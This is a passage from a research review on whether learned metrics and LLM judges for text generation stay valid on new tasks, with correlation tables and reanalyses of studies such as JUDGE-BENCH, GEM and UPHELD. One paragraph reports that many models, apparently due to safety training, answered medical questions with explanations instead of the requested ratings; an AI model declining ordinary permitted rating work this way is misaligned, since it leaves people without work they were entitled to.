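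MoverScore is a clearer case of transfer, because the version in the table was also one of the two best on translation, with an average segment-level correlation of 0.74. It did much worse on the restaurant and hotel sentences that Novikova and colleagues collected, where no metric that Zhao and colleagues tried had a correlation above 0.30. MoverScore still did better than BLEU on informativeness, with correlations of 0.29 against 0.23 on BAGEL and 0.21 against 0.11 on SFHotel, but these are too low for judging single sentences.

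Zhao and colleagues suspect that BERT represents hotel names, place names and numbers poorly, which would contradict the assumption that its vectors work equally well everywhere. But raters also judged most of these sentences good, and a narrow spread of quality lowers correlations too. Halving the spread would by itself lower a correlation of 0.74 to about 0.49, and noisy ratings would lower it further. The figures therefore do not show how much validity MoverScore lost.

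Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, took a different approach to unfamiliar tasks. Their metric, UniEval, gives the language model T5 a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers trained it without human ratings, using human-written summaries as good examples and altered copies as bad ones. They made the bad copies by, for instance, swapping in a sentence from another summary or changing a number.

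The version of UniEval trained on summaries was also used to score sentences about restaurants and hotels, with only the questions changed. Its average Spearman correlation with human ratings of naturalness and informativeness was 0.28, compared with 0.17 for BERTScore and 0.15 for ROUGE. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, reached 0.26. T5, the model underlying UniEval, also reached 0.26 after general training on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence was acceptable English, before any training on judging summaries. That later training can therefore account for little of UniEval's success on these sentences.

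The version of UniEval trained on conversations also scored replies on whether they were understandable, a criterion it had not been trained to assess. Its correlation with raters' scores was 0.47, compared with 0.33 for the best version of USR, a metric designed for dialogue.

### Metrics that need no reference

A metric may move more easily if it measures something that different tasks have in common. Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, chose the quality of the language. GRUEN looks only at the output, and adds up four scores:

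- Grammaticality comes from BERT, which estimates how probable each sentence is and whether it is acceptable English. For the second estimate, it learned from 10,657 sentences that linguists had labelled.
- Non-redundancy falls when two sentences repeat too many of the same words.
- Focus falls when neighbouring sentences have little to do with each other.
- Coherence depends on whether another language model finds the order of the sentences natural.

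The table compares GRUEN with METEOR and SUM-QE, a metric trained on ratings of summaries. The figures are segment-level Spearman correlations.

| Texts and criterion | METEOR | SUM-QE | GRUEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, overall language quality | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Simplified sentences, grammar | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Compressed texts, grammar | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| BAGEL restaurant sentences, quality | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
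| SFRest restaurant sentences, quality | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| SFHotel hotel sentences, quality | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

GRUEN has the highest correlation in every row, though its lead over METEOR on simplified sentences is not significant. METEOR used eight references for each of those sentences, and Zhu and Bhat found that it and other reference-based metrics did worse with fewer.

GRUEN's correlations range from 0.19 to 0.65, so a developer could not have predicted its validity on a new data set from its results on summaries. Three of its four scores compare sentences with one another, so only grammaticality applies to a single-sentence output. Zhu and Bhat used some human ratings to tune GRUEN's settings. The metric's greatest limitation is that it does not use the input, so "Riverside serves cheap French food" scores well even if the restaurant is marked as expensive in the specification.

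*CLIPScore* (2021) dropped the references but kept the input, which for captioning is the picture. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web with their captions. CLIP turns the picture into a vector v and the caption into a vector c, and the score is

$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\ 0)$$

The CLIPScore paper reports that its metric, which uses no references, correlates better with human judgements than CIDEr or SPICE on several collections of captions. A version called RefCLIPScore, which combines this score with the caption's similarity to its closest reference, did better still.

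CLIPScore also worked well on clip-art scenes and on alt text, the short descriptions on web pages for people who cannot see the images. It was weaker than reference-based metrics on news captions, which often need information that is not in the picture. For example, a photograph may show a woman at a lectern, while a useful caption includes her name and what she has just announced. A reference can supply these details, but CLIP would have to recognise them.

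### Transfer after some ratings from the new task

The clearest test of how many new ratings a metric needs comes from BLEURT. Sellam and colleagues moved it from translation to the rated WebNLG texts that Shimorina had also analysed. Pairing every text with each of its references gave 4,677 rated pairs. They trained BLEURT on between none and about half of these pairs, then measured how well its scores agreed with the ratings on the rest. The remaining texts came from systems not in the training pairs in one set of tests, and from new inputs in the other.

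| Training before WebNLG | WebNLG ratings needed |
|---|---|
| BERT only | About a third of the data to beat the older metrics on most tests |
| BERT and artificial pairs | 836 pairs to be competitive |
| BERT, artificial pairs and translation ratings | None to match BERTScore |

The last row shows a successful transfer without new ratings, although BLEURT only matched a metric that had never learned from ratings. On translation, it had beaten such metrics. Its average segment-level Kendall correlation at WMT in 2017 was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for the best version of BERTScore and 0.32 for BLEU. Part of what BLEURT learned from translation ratings therefore seems not to have helped on WebNLG until it was trained on new ratings.

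The 836 rated pairs correspond to roughly 360 texts, since a text in this collection has a little over two references on average. A researcher would need to rate about that many texts for a modest validation study anyway. But even with the largest share of training data, BERT without the artificial pairs still lagged on meaning when the texts came from unseen systems, as they would for a developer scoring a new system.

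A critic that Yin Cui and colleagues built in 2018 shows how much training on the target task can achieve. It predicts from an image and a caption whether a person wrote the caption. On the 12 COCO entries, its correlations with the two human measures were 0.94 and 0.95, higher than those of any version of BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues point out that Cui's team optimised it for COCO and for these systems. In addition, one of the human measures was the share of captions that raters took for human writing, which is close to what the critic was trained to predict. The high correlations are therefore evidence that the critic fits COCO, but not that it would work on other captions.

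### Where transfer failed

SUM-QE was trained on ratings of summaries and then applied to the restaurant and hotel sentences without training on new ratings. Its correlation with language quality was 0.46 on news summaries but only 0.11 to 0.16 on these sentences. Noisy ratings and a narrow range of quality cannot fully explain the drop, because GRUEN reached 0.44 on the same hotel sentences. SUM-QE had learned from multi-sentence summaries, and the new texts were much shorter.

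Changing the criterion can reduce a metric's validity as much as changing the task. Zhong and colleagues trained separate versions of UniEval on single criteria and tested them on others, using the same summaries and raters throughout. The version trained on coherence had a correlation of 0.55 with ratings of coherence, while the one trained on factual consistency had a correlation of only 0.18. The version trained on relevance reached 0.54, probably because its training was so similar to the training for coherence. Both used summaries spoiled by replacing sentences, several for relevance and one for coherence.

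Comparing replies with references still worked poorly in dialogue when the metric used BERT's vectors. Zhong and colleagues tested metrics on replies from conversations about a given set of facts, which raters had judged for naturalness, coherence, engagement and use of the facts. BERTScore's average correlation with these ratings was 0.27, compared with 0.26 for BLEU on sequences of up to four words and 0.33 for METEOR. UniEval, which was trained on deliberately corrupted dialogue, reached 0.58, so the ratings were good enough to identify a better metric.

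ADEM did well on the data Lowe and colleagues built it for, with a correlation of 0.43 on held-out replies, but those replies came from the same four sources as its training data. Lowe and colleagues therefore retrained it four times, leaving out one source each time, and tested it on replies from the omitted source.

| Source left out of training | Spearman correlation on its replies |
|---|---|
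| TF-IDF | 0.19 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.03 |
| HRED | 0.15 |
| People | 0.22 |

Lowe and colleagues conclude that ADEM generalised to every source except the Dual Encoder. This overstates the result, since the correlation for HRED is not statistically significant. But the fall in correlation from 0.43 exaggerates the loss of validity, because replies from a single source vary less in quality than replies from four. Halving the spread in quality would by itself reduce 0.43 to 0.23. Each figure is also uncertain by about ±0.16, so the test cannot show whether unfamiliar systems caused the fall.

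Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) provided stronger evidence against ADEM in *Re-evaluating ADEM*. They took Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average, altered them in various ways and compared ADEM's scores before and after.

| Reply given to ADEM | Average score |
|---|---|
| The real reply | 2.75 |
| The real reply with its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| The real reply with its words jumbled | 2.73 |
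| The previous conversation repeated as a reply | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

ADEM scored almost everything close to 2.75. A metric can use a narrow range of scores and still rank replies correctly, but ADEM gave a stock phrase a higher average score than the real replies, and its scores barely changed when replies were turned into gibberish. Unfamiliar text cannot easily explain the failure, because the messages came from Twitter, like ADEM's training data. That training data contained few scrambled replies, if any, and ADEM's correlation of 0.43 on ordinary replies did not reveal the problem.

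Sai and colleagues blame ADEM's formula, which multiplies vectors together and, they argue, pushes the vectors for different replies close to one another. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM's scores stayed too close to the average. They attributed this to training on squared error, which penalises wrong extreme scores heavily and so favours predictions near the average. Both causes may have contributed.

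Later dialogue metrics mostly avoided training on ratings. In *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) tested 23 metrics on ten data sets, because researchers had evaluated most of the new metrics on different data, making the published correlations hard to compare. They warn that a metric trained on ratings may overfit to the topics and systems in its training data. Only ADEM and BLEURT were trained directly to predict human quality ratings. Many of the others were trained on conversations alone, for example to distinguish real replies from random ones. Twelve of the 23 metrics needed no reference.

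Such a metric can learn from any collection of conversations and does not penalise a reply for differing from the recorded one, which removes two obstacles to transfer. But it still depends on the conversations it learned from. Eight of the 23 metrics were trained on DailyDialog or an extension of it, so a good result on everyday conversations would be weak evidence that they work for technical support. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a metric trained on Twitter may work on Reddit, because both are online forums.

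### Comparing results between papers

Papers can report different figures even when they name the same metric and data. For MoverScore's correlation with the naturalness of SFHotel sentences, Zhao and colleagues report 0.27, Zhong and colleagues 0.24, and Zhu and Bhat −0.03. The papers may have handled multiple references differently or run different versions of MoverScore. The gap is larger than most of the differences between metrics in these studies, so it is safer to compare metrics within one paper than to compare the best published figure for each.

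### Continued use

All these correlations come from systems built in 2022 or earlier, and current language models make different and often subtler errors. Researchers still use several of the metrics, however. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses BLEURT, BLEU and a prompted language model to assess generated sentences. *BioPars* (2025) uses MoverScore for biomedical text in Persian. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) generates descriptions of traffic scenes and includes CLIPScore among its metrics. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) examines how well CLIPScore works in languages other than English.

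BERTScore has moved furthest from the tasks its developers tested it on. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) uses it in a study of air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. The paper notes that BERTScore correlates highly with human judgement, but the original evidence for that came from translations and captions. It reports precision, recall and F, the three versions whose correlations with human judgement on the COCO captions had ranged from −0.11 to 0.89.

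## Language models as judges of many tasks, 2023 to 2026

Learned metrics such as BLEURT often needed new ratings before they worked well on a new task. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate a text, so a developer can apply it to another task by rewriting the prompt, without collecting new ratings. The prompt usually contains an instruction, a criterion and its definition, a rating scale, the input and the text to rate. It may also include a reference text.

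Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, print a typical request. It gives the model two reports of a basketball game, defines coherence, which includes putting the facts in a natural order, and asks the model to name the best and the worst report. A developer who wants to evaluate grammar instead only has to replace the definition.

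An influential early judge was G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023. Given a task and a criterion, GPT-4 first writes out the steps of the evaluation and then follows them to score each text. Because a language model tends to give many texts the same whole number, G-Eval weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model would give it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_s s \cdot p(s)$$

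G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a 3 with probability 0.2, a 4 with 0.5 and a 5 with 0.3, the text scores 4.1. On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, G-Eval's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.51. The earlier UniEval also stated its criteria in words, but it needed special training.

An LLM judge could plausibly solve the transfer problem because it can read the input, work without a reference and follow the same instructions as the raters, whereas BLEU's formula stays the same whatever the raters assess. It is still uncertain whether the model applies those instructions to texts from a new task as the raters would.

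### Twenty data sets and eleven judges

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested eleven language models as judges on JUDGE-BENCH, a benchmark of over 70,000 items from 20 data sets with human annotations. The items include translations, summaries, chat replies, recipes, mathematical reasoning and toxic messages, some written by people and some by programs. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, Command R and R+, OLMo, Starling-7B and Mistral. Where the human raters' original instructions were available, the researchers used them as the prompt and added only a line telling the model to answer without explaining.

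The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings for some of the data sets, averaged over the rated properties. The last column shows how well a single rater's marks correlated with the combined marks of all raters, where the researchers could estimate this.

| Data set | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Single rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning (GSM8K) | 0.82 | 0.83 | |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
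| DailyDialog conversations | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.35 | 0.44 | |
| Topical Chat conversations | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Persona Chat conversations | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.61 |
| English–German translation, 2023 | 0.22 | 0.14 | |

GPT-4o had the highest average correlation across all the data sets with graded ratings, at 0.50, but its correlations varied almost as much within a task as between tasks. On conversations, they ranged from 0.22 to 0.69. Noisy ratings cannot explain the low correlation on Persona Chat, because single raters reached 0.61 there. The fall in correlation on translation between 2020 and 2023 is harder to interpret, because there is no figure for single raters in 2023 and the translation systems may have become more alike.

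How a judge is prompted also matters. GPT-4o reached a correlation of only 0.35 on SummEval, where G-Eval had reached 0.51 with the older GPT-4. G-Eval's written steps and weighted scores may account for some of the gap, though the two studies may also have computed their correlations differently. Bavaresco and colleagues tried worked examples, rephrased prompts and step-by-step reasoning, but none consistently improved agreement.

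An average over several properties can hide large differences between them. Mixtral 8x22B judged Persona Chat replies on two properties that raters had scored by category, and its average Cohen's kappa was 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.59. Those figures imply one kappa of almost 1 and another of about 0.16, so the model agreed almost perfectly with people on one property and only slightly on the other, for the same replies. Across the data sets, every model's scores correlated weakly with ratings of how engaging a text was, and different models did best on different properties.

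All the models' ratings agreed more closely with those of non-experts than with those of experts, and agreed more closely with human ratings on texts written by people than on texts written by programs. The second result is a concern because developers mostly want to evaluate programs. Bavaresco and colleagues take it as a sign that language models favour machine-written text. But the two kinds of text came from different data sets, with different tasks and raters, and these differences may also have contributed.

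Bavaresco and colleagues advise developers to validate a judge against human ratings of the task at hand before using it. They also warn that judges and raters may agree because they share a bias. Their figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of how well current models would do. The advice to validate is harder to dismiss, because a judge's results on one set of conversations poorly predicted its results on another.

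### Describing data

By this time, data-to-text generation had largely replaced surface realisation as a test bed. In data-to-text tasks such as WebNLG, the program must describe every fact in its input and add none. In *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) used the human ratings from WebNLG's 2020 competition, which cover 178 inputs and 17 sets of texts, one of them written by people. They gave the human raters' instructions to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Command R+ and averaged the three models' scores.

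The first column of numbers below shows the Pearson correlations they report between these scores and the human ratings. The second shows the correlations we calculated from the published averages after leaving out the four systems that people rated worst.

| Criterion | All 17 | Without the four worst |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Coverage of the data | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.94 | 0.24 |
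| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Text structure | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Huidrom and Belz conclude that LLM judges are especially good at evaluating content. Without the four worst systems, that advantage disappears and text structure has the highest correlation. The lower figures do not prove that the judges were bad at comparing good systems, because people scored the 13 remaining sets of texts between 92.6 and 95.2 out of 100 for relevance, and such a narrow range lowers any correlation. But the high correlations in the first column are mostly evidence that these judges could recognise four poor systems, which BLEU can often do too.

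Some of the LLM judges' errors are large enough to matter to a developer. People gave the system RALI 77.8 points for fluency and ranked it 13th, while the LLM judges gave it 94.9 and ranked it seventh.

The paper also reports that the LLM judges agreed with the combined human ratings far better than single raters did (correlations of 0.68 or 0.69). This comparison may be unfair because the judges' figures match the averages for whole systems, whereas the single raters' figures seem to come from individual texts, where ratings are much noisier.

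Small changes in the request had large effects on the smaller models. When the researchers replaced the raters' full instructions with a short request that kept the definitions, Mistral's correlation for correctness fell from 0.93 to 0.72. Removing the definitions as well raised it to 0.90. Llama's correlation for coverage was 0.84 with the short request and definitions, but only 0.21 without the definitions. Command R+, a much larger model, stayed at 0.93 or above on both criteria with all three requests. Restating a criterion for a new task therefore changes the metric slightly and may change its validity.

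#### The GEM shared task

The GEM shared task, a competition for text generators, compared human and LLM judges on more recent systems. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of input: true facts, facts with the names swapped (Lady Gaga might get Barack Obama's year of birth) and facts about invented people and things. The last two make it harder for a system to rely on what it has memorised. Crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Four models received the same instructions: o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

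The table shows average scores in English for the six systems that took part in every test. A high score for omissions means that the text left little out.

| System | Omissions, people | Omissions, LLMs | Fluency, people | Fluency, LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.89 | 6.85 | 5.98 | 6.95 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.58 | 6.57 | 5.78 | 6.87 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.57 | 6.78 | 4.60 | 5.85 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.43 | 6.56 | 5.75 | 6.93 |
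| OSU-CompLing | 4.73 | 6.19 | 5.23 | 6.82 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.47 | 5.46 | 5.07 | 6.61 |

The LLM judges scored every system higher than people did, and very often gave the maximum of 7, but their rankings were close to the human ones. Spearman correlations were 0.89 for grammar and 0.94 for omissions, additions and fluency. With six systems, 0.94 means that two adjacent systems swapped places. In each ranking, the systems that swapped places did not differ significantly in their human ratings. This is better evidence of agreement than the correlations alone, though it covers only six systems.

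The LLM judges agreed less with people on parts of the data. For texts about facts from a newly collected source, people rated DipInfo-UniTo significantly more fluent than DCU-NLG-PBN, but the LLM judges significantly preferred DCU-NLG-PBN. For individual English texts, most correlations between an LLM judge's ratings and people's ratings on the same criterion were between 0.4 and 0.5. A developer could therefore use these judges to rank the systems, but not to filter out individual bad texts reliably.

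LLM judges can disagree with human raters without being wrong. RDFpyrealb, a rule-based program by Guy Lapalme, produced the least fluent sentences, but the LLM judges put it in the top group for leaving nothing out, while people put it in the second. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that awkward wording lowered the marks people gave for content. Scores for content and language correlated more strongly in the human ratings than in the LLM ratings. If the suggestion is right, the LLM judges followed the definition of the criterion more closely than people did, but were counted as less valid because their ratings differed from the human ones.

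#### When two human evaluations disagree

In their study of reproducibility, Huidrom and Belz used LLM judges to check human evaluations, reversing the usual procedure. They took three published evaluations, each of which other teams had repeated twice with contradictory results. One concerned Rotowire, a collection of basketball statistics and game reports. Its original coherence ratings correlated at 0.93 with those from the first repetition and at −0.57 with those from the second.

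Two groups of three models replaced the human raters. Both groups included Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the third model was either Qwen2.5 7B or Command R+. Their coherence ratings had correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 with the original ratings, which clearly supports the first repetition over the second. Twelve other comparisons, three on fact-checking explanations and nine on meeting summaries, gave similar results. Huidrom and Belz suspect that an error reversed the scores in the second Rotowire repetition.

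This is a sensible use of LLM judges, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the correlations. Rotowire had only five systems, and people wrote one set of the reports. On the meeting summaries, the human-written versions strongly affected the results. One group of judges (Granite 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2 72B) correlated at 0.93 with the original ratings, but the correlation falls to 0.24 if we leave the human summaries out of the published scores. Huidrom and Belz themselves hold that researchers must show again that a judge is reliable for each new task or domain.

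### Image captions

In captioning, a judge that reads only text cannot check a caption against the photograph. CLAIR, which David Chan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses reference captions instead. It prompts a language model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the candidate caption is to describe the same image as the references, and to give a reason. With scores averaged over GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM, its correlation with the experts' ratings on Flickr8K was about 40% higher than SPICE's.

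That is a large improvement without any training on captions. However, a judge can do well on Flickr8K just by recognising its many mismatched captions. Like CIDEr and SPICE, CLAIR cannot confirm a correct detail that no reference mentions. Newer judges that accept images can use the photograph itself, but a developer still has to test whether they detect the errors that matter, such as a wrong count or an object that is not there.

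### Conversation

LLM judges have had mixed results on open-domain dialogue, even with recent models. Dialogue should benefit most from the switch to LLM judges, since word-overlap metrics had failed worst there. They failed partly because a good reply may have nothing in common with the reference, and an LLM judge does not need a reference.

Language model judges agreed least with people on group conversations. *Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, compared judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash with people on social dialogue among several speakers. Cohen's kappa was between about 0.11 and 0.17, barely above chance. The judges could detect replies that went far off topic, but they preferred replies in the style of an AI assistant to natural conversation, in which a short reply such as "ha, same" may be better than a complete and helpful paragraph.

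Conversations between two people are not always easier to judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a 2026 paper on training models to talk like people, compared three judges on 50 rated samples from DailyDialog. After much work on the prompt, the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations with human ratings of 0.34 for the intention behind a reply and 0.35 for its style. With so few samples, the true values could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. GPT-4o, an older model, had reached 0.69 on DailyDialog in JUDGE-BENCH, but for a different property, so this does not show that judges got worse.

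#### Replies compared with a scriptwriter's version

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a collection of conversations by professional scriptwriters. The speakers have a practical aim, such as choosing a car or fixing a printer. At each turn, language models wrote alternatives to the scriptwriter's reply. Five annotators rated how similar each alternative was to the original in content and style, and judged whether it was a reasonable reply.

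The researchers then tested metrics and LLM judges against these ratings, and trained several models to combine their scores. They trained these models only on UPHELD and then applied them to two other collections, LLM Arena and Topical-Chat, which directly tests transfer. The table gives correlations with content ratings.

| Method | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of sentence vectors | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
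| ROUGE, single words | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, scale of 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Combination, linear regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Combination, random forest | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are weak evaluators of longer conversations. Their figures are poor evidence for this, because the annotators compared each reply with the scriptwriter's, while the paper describes its judges as working without a reference. A judge without access to the scriptwriter's reply cannot assess how similar another reply is to it. The sentence vectors that the researchers computed for both replies do measure this similarity. The judges did even worse when given the annotators' instructions, so the missing reference may not fully explain their poor results. The main text does not name the judge model, so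 it is impossible to tell whether a newer one would do better.

The random forest, which combines the metrics by averaging many decision trees, was best on UPHELD and worst on LLM Arena. Its correlation for style fell from 0.61 on UPHELD to 0.04 on LLM Arena. Linear regression, which gives each metric a fixed weight, was slightly worse on UPHELD but still did well on both other collections. A flexible method can evidently learn peculiarities of one data set that do not exist in another, so the highest correlation on the source task was a bad reason to choose the random forest for a new task.

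Some of the disagreement in UPHELD also came from the annotators, whose average kappa was 0.33. The yes-or-no judge matched the annotators' most common answer 93% of the time when all five gave it, and about 76% of the time when only two did. Subasic and colleagues take this as a sign that some replies are hard for anyone to rate.

#### The same judge in three languages

A change of language can also make a judge less valid. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six language models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 conversations per model in each language. They reasoned that if it applied the same standards in every language, it should rank the six models in much the same order in each.

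They report that the rankings were stable for grammar, readability and fluency, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.70 between the three languages. For coherence, the correlation was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. They conclude that judges can assess the surface features of a text across languages, but not the coherence of a conversation.

The published averages do not fit this conclusion:

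| Model that wrote the conversations | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The same two models have the highest average coherence scores in all three languages, the same two come next and the same two are last. Rankings based on these averages have Kendall correlations of about 0.8 or more between languages. Chung and Freienthal may have calculated their correlations in another way, but unless that explains why their figures differ from these, the study is weak evidence that judgements of coherence fail to transfer. Even stable rankings would not prove the judge valid, because it could make the same mistakes in every language. Only the Estonian conversations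 had human ratings, and the three annotators agreed only moderately.

#### More favourable results

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) studied role-play conversations for professional training. Their 38 participants preferred replies written by people to those written by a language model, and found that the model's replies got worse as a conversation went on. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed strongly with these judgements, which is evidence that language models do not always favour machine-written text.

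The newest judges in these studies did well on spoken conversation. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) evaluates systems that can listen and speak at the same time. Five experts watched recordings of 100 conversations and answered the judge's questions with yes, partly or no. Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of the experts in 89.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 85.0%. The experts agreed with one another in 77% to 88% of cases.

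A majority is easier to match than another individual, so these figures do not mean that Opus 5 was better than an expert. Suppose that each expert independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. Two experts will then agree 82% of the time, but a sixth expert will match the majority of the other five about 89% of the time. Under that simplified assumption, Opus 5 was about as reliable as one more expert, which would still be a very good result for an automatic judge. Researchers would have to test the same model on group chats to learn how well it judges them.

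### Why a judge can fail on a new task

Even when an LLM judge can apply a criterion, other qualities of the text can affect its judgements. In LLMBar, one of the data sets in JUDGE-BENCH, judges decide which of two answers better follows an instruction. GPT-4o's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.84 on ordinary examples, but 0.58 on examples in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. For Mixtral 8x7B, it fell from 0.54 to 0.06. When good answers are also polished, a preference for polish does little harm, and a validation study will not reveal it. Samanta and colleagues found that in casual conversation the same preference can make a judge rank replies in the wrong order.

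One possible source of such preferences is the probability that a language model assigns to every text, based on how well each word follows from the words before it. In 2024, Masanari Ohi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to overrate texts to which they assigned high probability and underrate those to which they assigned low probability, including in data-to-text generation. Two sentences can state the same facts in a different word order and have quite different probabilities. The bias resembles BLEU's bias towards common phrases, except that the standard is the model's training data instead of a few references. It should matter most where good texts are unusual, such as jokes, slang or replies from a character with a strong personality.

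A judge's standards may also shift from one comparison to the next. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even the leading models of the time judged answers to the same question inconsistently, depending on which pair they saw. The judges became more consistent when they first wrote a marking scheme for the question and used it for every pair. A consistent judge may still be invalid, because its scheme may reward the wrong things.

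Safety training can interfere with how models rate text on sensitive topics. Many of the models in JUDGE-BENCH responded to medical questions with explanations instead of ratings. GPT-4o's kappa with human ratings was 0.01 on a data set about medical safety and −0.24 on one about the safety of chatbot conversations. Individual human raters also agreed poorly with the combined ratings on the chatbot data set, at 0.27, so part of the problem is that people disagree about what is safe.

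Test data that a judge saw in training can cause the opposite error and make the judge look more valid than it is. Texts from older competitions have been public for years, so a model may have seen them, perhaps with their ratings. Sedoc and colleagues note that language models had already seen the WebNLG inputs and human-written references. A judge that agrees with human ratings on such data may not agree with them on a developer's new texts.

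A developer can test for some of these problems by choosing a judge on one group of tasks and evaluating it on another. *DialFork* (2026), which examines whether chatbots follow the procedures they are given, did this with 13 candidate judges and 428 human-annotated conversations. The researchers chose the judge that agreed best with the annotators on hotel bookings, reports of bank fraud and questions about the weather. They then measured the same judge's agreement with the annotators on flight bookings and party planning, whose procedures it had not seen.

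## Checks made before a metric is used on a new task, 2021 to 2026

*DialFork* could test its judge on new tasks because it had human ratings for all of them. Most people who move a metric or an LLM judge to a new task don't test it against human ratings first, although Wei described how to do this for metrics in 2019 and Bavaresco and colleagues urged it for judges.

### How often researchers check

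Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 110 papers from 2023. Of these, 36 came from INLG, a specialist conference on text generation, and 74 from the generation track of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Of the 102 papers that evaluated a generation system, 98 used automatic metrics, 59 used human raters and 53 used both. Most of those 53 did not report, even informally, whether the metric scores agreed with the human ratings.

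Few papers gave a reason for trusting their metrics. Schmidtová and colleagues counted 283 differently named metrics. In 486 of about 630 uses, the researchers who used the metric gave no reason for choosing it. In 65 they said they were following earlier work, and in only five they mentioned that the metric correlated with human judgement. Some teams may have wanted metrics and raters to measure different things, but readers cannot know this unless the teams say so.

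The survey has no separate figures for how often researchers checked metrics on each task. The numbers would have been small, because only thirteen of the papers dealt with dialogue replies and two with surface realisation. Image captioning is not in the survey's list of tasks.

LLM judges have since become common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers published from 2020 to 2025. They analysed the 3,334 papers that dealt with the 30 most common generation tasks, and about 95% of these used automatic metrics. The share using an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43%.

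Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 433 also had a human evaluation, and 254 (37% of the 679) compared the two. Yang and colleagues stress a lower figure, fewer than 8%, which is the share of all papers that validated a judge, including papers that didn't use one. Of the 179 papers that used both methods without comparing them, 76% applied at least one criterion in both evaluations. These roughly 137 papers could probably have checked their judge against human ratings they already had.

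*Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) searched 24,291 papers by keyword and found a more favourable result. Of the papers with an LLM judge, 61% also had a human evaluation, close to the 64% in the other analysis. Of the papers with both, 86% mentioned validating the judge or checking its output by hand, which is 53% of all papers with a judge. This is higher than the 37% in the other analysis, probably because the search also counted papers that only looked over some of the judge's answers, which is easier than measuring its agreement with raters. In both analyses, a large share of judges were unchecked.

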